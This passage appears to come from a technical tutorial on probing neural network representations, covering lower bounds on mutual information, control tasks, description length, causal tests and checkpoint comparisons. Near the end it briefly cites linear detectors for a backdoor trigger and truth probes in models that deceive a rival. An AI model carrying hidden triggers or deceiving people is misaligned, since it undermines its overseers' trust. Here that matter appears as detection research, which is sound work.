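If the researcher fixed the class proportions by design, H(Y) has no sampling error. Otherwise the researcher has to estimate it from label counts, which tends to underestimate it by about (C − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for C classes and N labels, or 0.003 bits for ten classes and 2,000 labels. This makes the bound slightly more conservative.

Random error matters more when the classes are skewed. With the shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 used earlier, 2,000 labels give an entropy of 0.516 bits with a standard error of 0.025. Counting more labels reduces this error without running the network on more examples, since H(Y) doesn't depend on the activations. If the labels come from the test set, the bootstrap should recompute the entropy in every draw.

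Taking the class frequencies from the training set can make the result too high. Mussabayeva and colleagues score each test example by

log2 [q(y|z) / q0(y)]

where q0 is the frequency of the class in the training set, slightly smoothed. The average of this score is the cross-entropy of q0 minus the cross-entropy of the probe. The cross-entropy of q0 is at least H(Y), and it is larger whenever the training and test frequencies differ.

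In the brain recordings, one experiment supplied 46% of the training trials and 55% of the test trials. The cross-entropy of q0 on the test trials was 1.465 bits, while the entropy of the test labels was 1.445 bits. The published scores are therefore about 0.02 bits higher than H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy. This difference is small compared with the intervals, but it would matter for a score near zero. Mussabayeva and colleagues present their score as linearly usable information and state that it is not mutual information.

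### Picking the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the highest score. This biases the reported score upward, as does picking the best of several probes on the test set. With 2,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. In practice, the layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors are correlated and the bias is usually smaller.

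Acharya and colleagues measured this bias on their spelling tasks. They divided the words into three parts and tested on each part in turn, choosing the layer by its accuracy on the other two. Reporting the best of the 12 layers instead raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. In the ten-class example, a drop from 85% to 83.1% would lower the accuracy bound by 0.11 bits, so this bias can be almost as large as the allowance for sampling error.

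Their correction is incomplete, as they point out, because they selected the layer for one part using accuracies from probes trained partly on that same part. Selecting the layer on the validation set from step 2 would keep the test examples out of the choice entirely.

The alternative is to keep the best test score and widen the margin. Dividing δ by 12 gives limits that hold for all 12 layers at once, including whichever one scored highest. In the ten-class example, the margin grows from 2.7 to 3.7 points and the lower limit falls from 2.09 to 2.03 bits. The increase is small because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of layers.

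### How much information a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos prove that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a sample of realistic size. The theorem concerns any rule B that turns N independent samples of a pair of variables into a number. It assumes that, for every possible joint distribution of the pair, B is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for every distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

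B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

in nats. For 2,000 samples the ceiling is 20.2 nats, or 29 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a guaranteed lower bound on the first is also one on the second. It then shows that a sample cannot distinguish a high-entropy distribution from a certain low-entropy one:

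1. Take a distribution with a very large number of possible values. Keep the kN² most likely ones unchanged, where k is a constant of about 34.
2. Spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. The new distribution has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
3. In a sample of N, values outside the most likely kN² almost never occur twice under either distribution. When none does, the pattern of repeats in the sample has the same probabilities in both cases.
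4. The rule must give a small number for the new distribution, so it must usually give a small number for the original one too.

The argument covers rules that depend only on how often values repeat, which McAllester and Stratos regard as the sample's only relevant information.

They prove a related limit of ln N nats for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions when one is fully known and the other can only be sampled. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) restate that limit for the case where both distributions are sampled, and conclude that a tight lower bound on mutual information needs a sample size exponential in the mutual information. This is a serious obstacle for methods that estimate how much information a representation contains about a whole image.

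The theorem's ceiling is not an obstacle for an ordinary probe. With ten classes, I(Y;Z) is at most 3.32 bits, and the ceiling is already 18.5 bits at the smallest sample size the theorem covers. The ceiling exceeds log2 C for any label with fewer than about 370,000 classes. Sampling error still matters, but it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test cases.

When the label distribution is known, the theorem doesn't apply, even if H(Y) is large. Its proof replaces the label distribution with one of lower entropy, and a researcher who has fixed the distribution can rule that replacement out. Suppose the label is a random string of 100 bits and a decoder recovers it perfectly from the representation in 2,000 independent tests. After mixing with λ = 0.01, no loss exceeds 106.6 bits, and the Hoeffding margin is 2.9 bits. The researcher can claim at least 97 bits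 with 95% confidence, far above the 29 bits that the theorem allows when the label distribution is unknown. The guarantee still holds for any distribution of activations.

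## Checking what a positive result reflects

A valid lower bound of 1 bit on new examples shows that the representation contains at least that much information about the label. It doesn't show that training put the information there, since an untrained network might preserve it just as well, or that the network uses it. Comparisons with other inputs and other labels help test whether the information came from training, but testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations.

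### Untrained networks and raw inputs

The simplest check is to repeat the measurement on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same examples, split and probe settings. Another is to probe the raw input or, for a language model, the fixed word embeddings. Without these checks, a researcher could attribute to training what the architecture or the input already provided.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model with a layer of fixed word embeddings and two further layers that take in the surrounding words. For comparison, they also ran ELMo's embeddings through an untrained network with random weights and probed the output. A linear probe trained to distinguish 45 parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on the untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, only 0.3 percentage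 points above the untrained network.

Random layers do well because they mix neighbouring words into each vector. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) found that a nonlinear probe was 91.3% accurate on ELMo's word embeddings, 95.7% accurate on random layers above those embeddings, and 97.8% accurate on the trained first layer. The random layers therefore achieved about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings.

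The same comparison in bits needs care, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference. Pimentel and colleagues work out the error. If a baseline B is a function of Z, then

estimated gain = true gain + (gap for B) − (gap for Z)

A poor probe on the baseline makes the gain look too large, and a poor probe on the representation makes it look too small. Suppose a linear probe gives 0.9 bits on the trained network and 0.6 bits on the untrained one. The 0.3-bit difference is a gain in linearly usable information, but I(Y;Z) may not have changed.

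### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech can also score well by recognising each word and recalling its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how easily a probe can do this:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, using the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
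3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Nothing about a new word predicts its random tag, so the probe can beat chance only on words it saw in training. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
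|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise a random tag for nearly every word. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo arranges words by part of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is commonly used to restrain probes, did not make this probe more selective.

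Selectivity depends on the representation too. The linear probe scored 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain that layer's higher accuracy on real tags.

The main objection is that selectivity measures a property of the probe, not the information in the representation. Once drawn, the random tags are a function of the word, so any representation that identifies the word contains complete information about them. A probe that scores 92.8% on the control task has extracted information that the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the strongest available probe, therefore see no reason to prefer a selective one.

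*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a control task with randomly assigned labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode such labels.

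Low selectivity therefore doesn't invalidate a bound on I(Y;Z), but it is a reason not to describe the result as grammatical structure when word identity would explain it. Splitting the data by word, as Acharya and colleagues did in their spelling tests, deals with memorisation more directly.

Control labels can also test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a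 randomly chosen failure. Probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they had detected more than position.

### Description length

Two representations can support equally accurate probes even if one probe needs far more training data. Voita and Titov propose measuring this cost in bits. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. If both hold the same probe, the sender can transmit a label in −log2 q(y|z) bits. The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the online code builds one as the labels arrive:

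1. The two agree on the probe's form, its training procedure and its random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first t_1 labels at log2 C bits each.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block.
4. They repeat step 3 until the sender has transmitted all n labels.

The total length, with S blocks ending at t_1, t_2, …, t_S = n, is

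L = t_1 log2 C − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log2 q_i(y_j | z_j)

where q_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block held 0.1% of the data and each later one roughly doubled the total.

This invented example has 1,600 labels in two balanced classes. The code length for each block is the number of labels in it times the probe's cross-entropy on them.

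| Labels sent | Cross-entropy, representation A | Cost A (bits) | Cross-entropy, representation B | Cost B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 (no probe) | 100 | 1 (no probe) | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.35 | 70 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.30 | 240 | 0.30 | 240 |
| Total | | 580 | | 770 |

The final probes have the same cross-entropy and give the same bound of 0.70 bits. The code for B is 190 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that cross-entropy.

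Each block tests a probe on labels it has not yet seen, so H(Y) − L/n is also a lower bound on I(Y;Z) in expectation. This bound is 0.64 bits for A and 0.52 for B, both below the final probe's 0.70, because L includes the early probes' errors. Description length is therefore useful for comparing how easily a probe learns from two representations, but the final probe gives a tighter bound.

On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the embeddings encode random tags better than parts of speech. The control tags were easier to predict because the embeddings identify the word, which determines its control tag but not always its part of speech. The online code was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the control tags (302,000 bits), because the probe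 had to learn each word's random tag separately, whereas words with the same real tag share patterns.

The random seed also affected code length less than it affected accuracy. With one seed, accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another it was higher for the second (97.48% to 97.38%). The code lengths of the two layers were clearly different.

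Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which gets longer when the probe needs more complex weights, rather than when it needs more training data. The two codes mostly agreed. One exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was longer for ELMo's trained second layer than for a random one (56,800 bits against 54,300), but the online code was shorter (55,000 against 65,000). Both codes still depend on the type of probe. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) applied the variational code to checkpoints of a language model and reported each length relative to that of the untrained network.

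### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what a representation adds. Suppose there are four equally common tags: noun, proper noun, verb and auxiliary verb. The baseline B separates nouns and proper nouns from verbs and auxiliaries, while the representation Z separates nouns and verbs from proper nouns and auxiliaries. Each provides 1 bit about the tag, so the difference is zero, even though B and Z together identify the tag.

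*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with the combined probe described earlier, which receives B and Z together. The conditional value is the cross-entropy of a probe on B alone minus the cross-entropy of the combined probe. In the example, this difference is 1 bit.

Conditional probing helps settle the question about ELMo's two layers. With the word embeddings as B, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits about the part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the first layer's apparent advantage therefore came from information the embeddings already supplied. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the first layer's advantage shrank less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. For parts of speech in RoBERTa, conditioning gave deeper layers the benefit mentioned earlier, but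 it did not change the pattern for names or sentiment.

A probe that receives both B and Z can always ignore B, so in theory the conditional value is never below the plain difference. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional value was 0.17 bits and the plain difference was 0.18, presumably because of estimation error. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 bits in these results therefore deserve little weight.

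The conditional value can be positive even when Z adds no information about Y to B, because B may contain the information in a nonlinear form that Z makes linear. The value is therefore not always a lower bound on I(Y;Z|B), the mutual information that Z adds to B. It is a lower bound, apart from errors caused by rare words, when B has one entry per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for all others. A linear probe on B can then match the label frequencies for every word exactly, so its cross-entropy equals H(Y|B), apart from those errors.

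### Floors and ceilings

*How High Is 0.6?* places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a restricted set of simple inputs, which the researcher chooses in advance. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the representation recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

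For the network trained on records of Othello games, the restricted input includes which player placed each disc but not the flips that later change its colour. A decoder with only this input was 80% accurate at naming each square black, white or empty. The published linear probe scored 74%, so U is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The probe's accuracy is well above the 46% expected by chance, but it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For labels that distinguish the player's own discs from the opponent's, the floor was 81%, and the linear probe's 99% accuracy recovers 92% of the headroom.

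The same comparison weakens a claim that Llama-2-Chat represents its users' age, gender, education and social status. Probes on its activations scored 94% to 98%, while a classifier that counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversation scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so these scores don't show whether the model has an internal representation of the user.

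When the data change, a probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen. In a simulated task of combining the results of several studies, a probe's R squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the studies became noisier. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the network recovered about the same share of the headroom, 78% before and 82% after. Judged by the raw scores alone, the representation would have seemed to get worse.

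Both reference points usually have to be estimated with trained decoders. If the decoder for the simple inputs is weak, the floor will be too low and the representation will look better than it is.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

For some applications, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes linear detectors for a language model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The detectors ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time, which makes them useful for monitoring regardless of how the model works. A claim about how the model produces its answers, however, needs an experiment on the activations.

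A removal test deletes the information and measures the effect on the network's output. For a two-class probe with weight vector w, the simplest version subtracts the part of the activations that lies along w:

z̃ = z − (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on z̃. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers often fit a new probe to z̃, remove its direction as well, and repeat. To help interpret the result, they can refit both a linear and a stronger probe after the removal to see whether any information remains. They can also remove the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal would do.

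Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on an input that has the property, saves the part of the activations that the probe reads, and inserts it during a run on an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts towards the property, that part influences the output.

### Quantities that are represented but not passed on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested both kinds of evidence on a task with a known formula. They trained three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to convert numbers to other bases. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the network outputs one digit of N in base B. For example, 300 is 1 × 256 + 2 × 16 + 12, so in base 16 the digit at position 1 is 2. The formula is

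digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

On combinations of number and base that were not in the training data, the networks were right 99.83% of the time on average.

The formula suggests an algorithm: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. Linear probes found every quantity in this sequence, in a plausible order:

| Quantity | Best R² in the trained networks | R² from N, B and D alone | Share of the gap to R² = 1 closed by training |
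|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| N / B^D, exact or rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Final digit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The last column compares the trained networks with the same networks before training, at layer 0 for B^D, layer 6 for the quotients and layer 9 for the final digit. The untrained networks already made the quotients highly decodable. Even at layer 6, where training helped most, it closed only a third of the remaining gap to an R squared of 1. For instance, if the trained R squared there was 0.95, the untrained one was about 0.93. In some places training lowered R squared, by up to 0.08. The other baseline, a linear regression on N, B and D, reached only 0.50 for the quotients, which on its own would suggest that the network did most of the division.

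Darade and Thorat split the probing data at random, which may also have helped the probes. B^D takes only a few dozen different values in that data, so a probe could have memorised many of them.

The probes found the quotients at the position of D in the prompt, so the causal tests examined what the output positions read from there. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when this reading was blocked in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 35% when it was blocked in layers 1 to 9. The outputs therefore depended mainly on what was read in the earliest layers, even though the quotients, which were most decodable at layer 2, remained highly decodable later.

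Darade and Thorat then tested what the connection carries. They ran the network on one prompt but, in every layer, replaced the vectors that the output positions read from D with those from a second prompt. If those vectors carried N/B^D, using a second prompt with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did using one with a different base. When the second prompt differed only in D, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The connection therefore carried the requested position rather than the quotient.

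A search for the connections the network needs gave a similar result. N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes, and a fifth of the candidate connections was enough for 93.4% accuracy. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions, so the network may still carry out the division there.

### What a failed intervention can rule out

Swapping N and B left the answer unchanged, but swapping D through the same connection changed almost every answer. The method could therefore alter the output, so a technical fault is unlikely to explain why the N and B swaps had no effect. For the prompts tested, these results are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the output relies on a quotient from that position.

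Without such a comparison, an unchanged output is much weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may store the same information twice or have another route to the same behaviour, so removing one copy may not change the output. The removal may also be incomplete. In the earlier example of two numbers whose label depends on whether they match, a linear probe finds no direction to remove, so the full bit of information stays available to later layers. The network may also use the information for behaviour the experiment did not measure.

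A change in the output can also be misleading, because removing one property may damage others that share its directions. If removing part-of-speech information also removes information about word identity, a language model's predictions will get worse whether or not it uses the part of speech. Careful researchers therefore report the layer, the information removed, the behaviour measured, and how many bits about the removed property a refitted probe can still extract.

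## Comparing checkpoints and reading the curve

Probe accuracy at one checkpoint gives a lower bound on I(Y;Z), and a series of checkpoints gives a curve of these bounds. The curve is meaningful only if the researcher measures every checkpoint in the same way. Even then, the bound can rise while the true information stays level or falls.

### Measuring every checkpoint in the same way

1. Choose the examples, labels, data split, layers and word positions before looking at any results, and use them for every checkpoint.
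2. Keep the type of probe and the fitting procedure the same. The chosen penalty may differ between checkpoints, but the list of penalties and the rule for choosing one should not.
3. Include the untrained network, and space the early checkpoints closely, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because networks usually change fastest at the start.
4. Save the probe's loss on each test example, with an identifier for the example.
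5. Repeat the series on networks trained from several random seeds.
6. Report each bound in bits and as a share of H(Y).

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied whether language models track which task belongs to which name in a list. They discarded an older plot because it used test accuracy to pick the best layer. They also dropped Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints had duplicate weights, which would show up as a false plateau. For another comparison, they had not saved trial identities, so they could not follow individual examples across checkpoints.

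Saving the identifiers also makes the comparison more precise. The cross-entropy bound rises by the average decrease in loss, because H(Y) cancels. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 1 bit and a correlation of 0.8 between two checkpoints. If both checkpoints are tested on the same 2,000 independent examples, the standard error of the change is 0.014 bits, compared with 0.032 if each had its own test set of that size.

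An interval from the test set describes only one trained network, so Kleinman and colleagues repeated their measurements with different random initialisations. Each run should have its own line on the plot. If the bound jumps from 0 to 1 bit at step 1,000 in one run, 2,000 in another and 4,000 in a third, the average rises in three steps of a third of a bit, even though each network made a single jump.

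Dividing the mutual information estimate by H(Y) puts labels with different entropies on the same scale, from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the shape of a curve if H(Y) is constant during training. But if the label depends on the network itself, such as whether it answered a question correctly, H(Y) changes as the network trains, and the researcher has to recompute it at every checkpoint.

### What the difference between two bounds can show

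Write b for the bound, I for the true information and G for the gap, with 1 for the earlier checkpoint and 2 for the later one. As with the comparison of a representation and a baseline,

b2 − b1 = (I2 − I1) + (G1 − G2)

A bound that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 bits is therefore compatible with true information that falls from 1.0 to 0.8, if the gap shrinks from 0.5 bits to zero. Since the true information lies between the bound and H(Y) at both checkpoints, all that follows is

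b2 − H(Y) ≤ I2 − I1 ≤ H(Y) − b1

If H(Y) is 1 bit, the true change in information in this example is between −0.2 and +0.5 bits. The lower limit of such a range is never positive and the upper limit is never negative, so two lower bounds on the information can never prove by themselves that it rose or fell. If both bounds are close to H(Y), they can prove that the information hardly changed.

A curve can rise without any change in the information. For example, let Y be the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. (This is the earlier example of two matching numbers in a different notation.) At an early checkpoint, Z holds the two bits as separate activations, and at a later one it holds their exclusive-or as a single activation.

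| Quantity, in bits | Z holds the two bits | Z holds the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| True information I(Y;Z) | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy bound, best logistic probe | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy bound, best linear threshold | 0.19 | 1 |
| Confusion matrix, best linear threshold | 0.31 | 1 |

At the early checkpoint, the logistic probe again gives both labels a probability of one half. A linear threshold that outputs 0 only when both bits are 0 is correct for three of the four combinations, and Fano's inequality converts 75% accuracy to 0.19 bits. The confusion matrix gives 0.31 bits because an output of 0 is always correct, while an output of 1 is correct two times in three. A logistic probe cannot match those probabilities because its log-odds are a sum of separate contributions from the two bits, so it cannot give three combinations the same probability and the fourth a different one.

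A logistic probe fitted to a finite sample would have small random weights instead of exact zeros. Its accuracy on new data could be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the signs of those weights, so an accuracy curve might fluctuate widely early in training while the cross-entropy bound stays near zero.

The true information can even fall while the bound rises. Suppose the later checkpoint keeps only one activation, which equals the exclusive-or for 96.9% of inputs and is wrong equally often whether the exclusive-or is 0 or 1. The true information then falls from 1 bit to 0.8, while the logistic probe's bound rises from 0 to 0.8.

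Kleinman and colleagues describe usable information as comparable across training, which is correct for their type of decoder but does not extend to I(Y;Z).

### Why the information often stays the same

As noted earlier, I(Y;Z) stays the same throughout training if the network never gives two different inputs the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that language models have this property, which mathematicians call injectivity. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it under these conditions:

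- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, with at least one attention head in every block.
- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around each point. The common GELU activation function qualifies, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
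- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, on the full data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same final vector at their last token (a word or piece of a word).

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate any two given prompts, so randomly drawn weights give both prompts the same vector with probability zero. They then show that a gradient descent step cannot map a region of weights with volume to a set without any, so training does not create collisions either.

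The last vector of the final layer is computed from the vectors at all positions in any earlier layer, so those vectors together also identify the prompt.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for the whole sequence of vectors at each layer of a transformer with random initial weights. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that, for the last token's vector alone, each layer falls into one of two cases: either some prompts collide for all weights, or none collide for almost all weights. The input embeddings belong to the first case because, before any attention, the last vector depends only on the last token and its position.

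Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six trained models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then built a decoder that recovers a prompt token by token, by running the model on candidate tokens and keeping the one whose vector matches. Given the vectors at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. An ordinary probe is far weaker because it has no access to the network's weights.

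A similar result holds for classifiers, but only on a finite dataset. Geiger notes that for almost all weights, most deterministic networks give distinct activations to the distinct inputs in a dataset, so I(Y;Z) equals I(Y;X) on that dataset throughout training. Neither result covers a probe that reads a single neuron or an average over positions. In those cases, the true information may change during training.

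### What noise and rounding change

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. von Strauss extends it to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are common in practice. Rounding the activations can also merge two vectors. If the closest two are a distance m apart, the smallest error per vector that can merge any pair is m/2, which is enough to move both to the midpoint between them.

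In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs after rounding to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, which is consistent with this because they left the activations at higher precision. A collision removes label information only if the merged prompts can have different labels. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, the separation between prompts, relative to the size of the activations, did not drift systematically during training.

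Numerical precision should also stay the same across the series. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit formats and found that the difference between the resulting vectors grew from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.92 at the last. Switching formats halfway through a series could therefore look like an effect of training.

Unlike rounding, random noise can make the true information rise or fall gradually. Suppose that, in the exclusive-or example, noise flips each of the two stored bits 10% of the time. Their exclusive-or is then wrong 18% of the time, and I(Y;Z) is 0.32 bits. If training strengthens the signal until noise flips each bit only 1% of the time, I(Y;Z) rises to 0.86 bits. The logistic probe's bound is 0 at both checkpoints, so the curve can stay flat while the true information rises.

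### Refitted and frozen probes

A refitted probe is retrained at each checkpoint and measures how much information a linear decoder could extract there, while a frozen probe is trained once and applied unchanged to test whether the old decoder still works. Both give valid lower bounds on mutual information, because the bound holds for any fixed rule that turns activations into probabilities. The frozen probe's bound is usually looser.

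Suppose a third checkpoint in the exclusive-or example stores the opposite of the bit the second stored. The frozen probe is now wrong every time, and its cross-entropy bound is far below zero. A refitted probe still gives 1 bit, and so does the frozen probe's confusion matrix, because with two classes a guess that is always wrong identifies the label.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed a less extreme version of this, in which the performance of frozen probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto then fitted an affine map between the old and new activations on matching inputs, without using labels, and the map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance.

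In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions, and newly fitted linear probes lost accuracy too. Dingeto concludes that the information itself was gone. This is possible, but linear probes can't confirm it because the model may still encode the information nonlinearly.

Frozen probes sometimes keep working as the model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict how well a language model performs on benchmarks. A probe from step 400,000 still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. AUROC is a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cautions against assuming that a probe has failed just because the activations have measurably shifted.

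Using both a frozen and a refitted probe helps to separate the causes of a fall in accuracy. Suppose the frozen probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, while the refitted probe's falls only to 80%. Refitting has then recovered half of the loss, and the rest reflects either a fall in what a linear probe could extract or a worse fit. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that the accuracies of frozen and refitted probes changed differently during post-training.

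A refitted probe may learn a different property that happens to match the label in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes for truth in models that sometimes deceive a rival. It fitted the probes on trials involving an ally and compared different versions of the model's instructions. For one version, the frozen and refitted probes both scored 1.000 on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. On a different task, frozen probes fell as low as 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000. Neither kind is reliable alone, so a researcher should score both on the same test examples, including some where the label differs from the properties a probe is likely to learn instead.

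### Carrying a bound from a later layer to an earlier one

Within one checkpoint, a later layer can improve the bound for an earlier one. If the network computes Z_late entirely from Z_early, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y;Z_early) ≥ I(Y;Z_late) ≥ the bound from Z_late

A researcher can therefore give each layer the highest bound found at that layer or any later one, after widening the error margins to account for picking the highest of several bounds. The network's own answers also provide a bound. If they match a balanced two-class label 90% of the time, every complete layer before them contains at least 0.53 bits of information about the label.

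In a transformer, a complete layer means the activations at every position the later vector could draw on. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that attention lets the state at one position use the states at all earlier positions. Suppose the first word of a prompt supplies one bit and the second word supplies the other. Before attention, the vector at the second word contains only its own bit, which gives no information about the exclusive-or. After attention, the vector at that position can hold the exclusive-or, so a probe there can give a lower bound of 1 bit. That bound also applies to the two earlier vectors together, but not to the second word's earlier vector alone.

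Scores computed from a model's state cannot contain more information than the state itself, but estimates from separately fitted probes often violate this ordering. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a decoder that read Pythia-1.4B's final state with one that read only the scores the model computes from that state for the 25 possible answers. At step 1,000, on the trials the model got wrong, the decoder that read the scores had an average loss 1.811 lower. The difference must come from the decoders, which had only 20 training examples per class and were both close to the chance accuracy of 4%.

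Bounds cannot move between checkpoints in this way, because no checkpoint computes its activations from those of another.

### Readings of a rise, a fall and a plateau

The table assumes a refitted linear probe and a difference larger than the sampling error.

| Linear curve | Test | Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stronger probe | High at both checkpoints | The information became easier to extract linearly |
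| Rises | Stronger probe | Also rises | The information became easier for both probes to extract, or the true information rose |
| Falls | Stronger probe | Stays level | The information became less linear |
| Falls | Other layers and positions | Rises elsewhere | The information became easier to extract in another place |
| Level | Frozen probe | Falls | The activations changed, but the linearly usable information did not |
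| Level near zero | Stronger probe | Well above zero | The linear probe misses information that is present |
| Level near H(Y) | None needed | | The true information has hardly changed |

A stronger probe can rule out a large change in the true information only when its lower bound is near H(Y) at both checkpoints. In the noise-free exclusive-or example, the bound from a probe with two hidden units can reach 1 bit both before and after the linear probe's curve rises, which proves that the true information did not change. If the stronger probe's bound instead rose from 0.4 to 0.7 bits, the true information could have changed by anything from −0.3 to +0.6 bits. For a language model that meets the conditions for injectivity, the rise would more likely reflect a change in how easily the probes can extract the information.

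## What probes show in image classifiers and small networks

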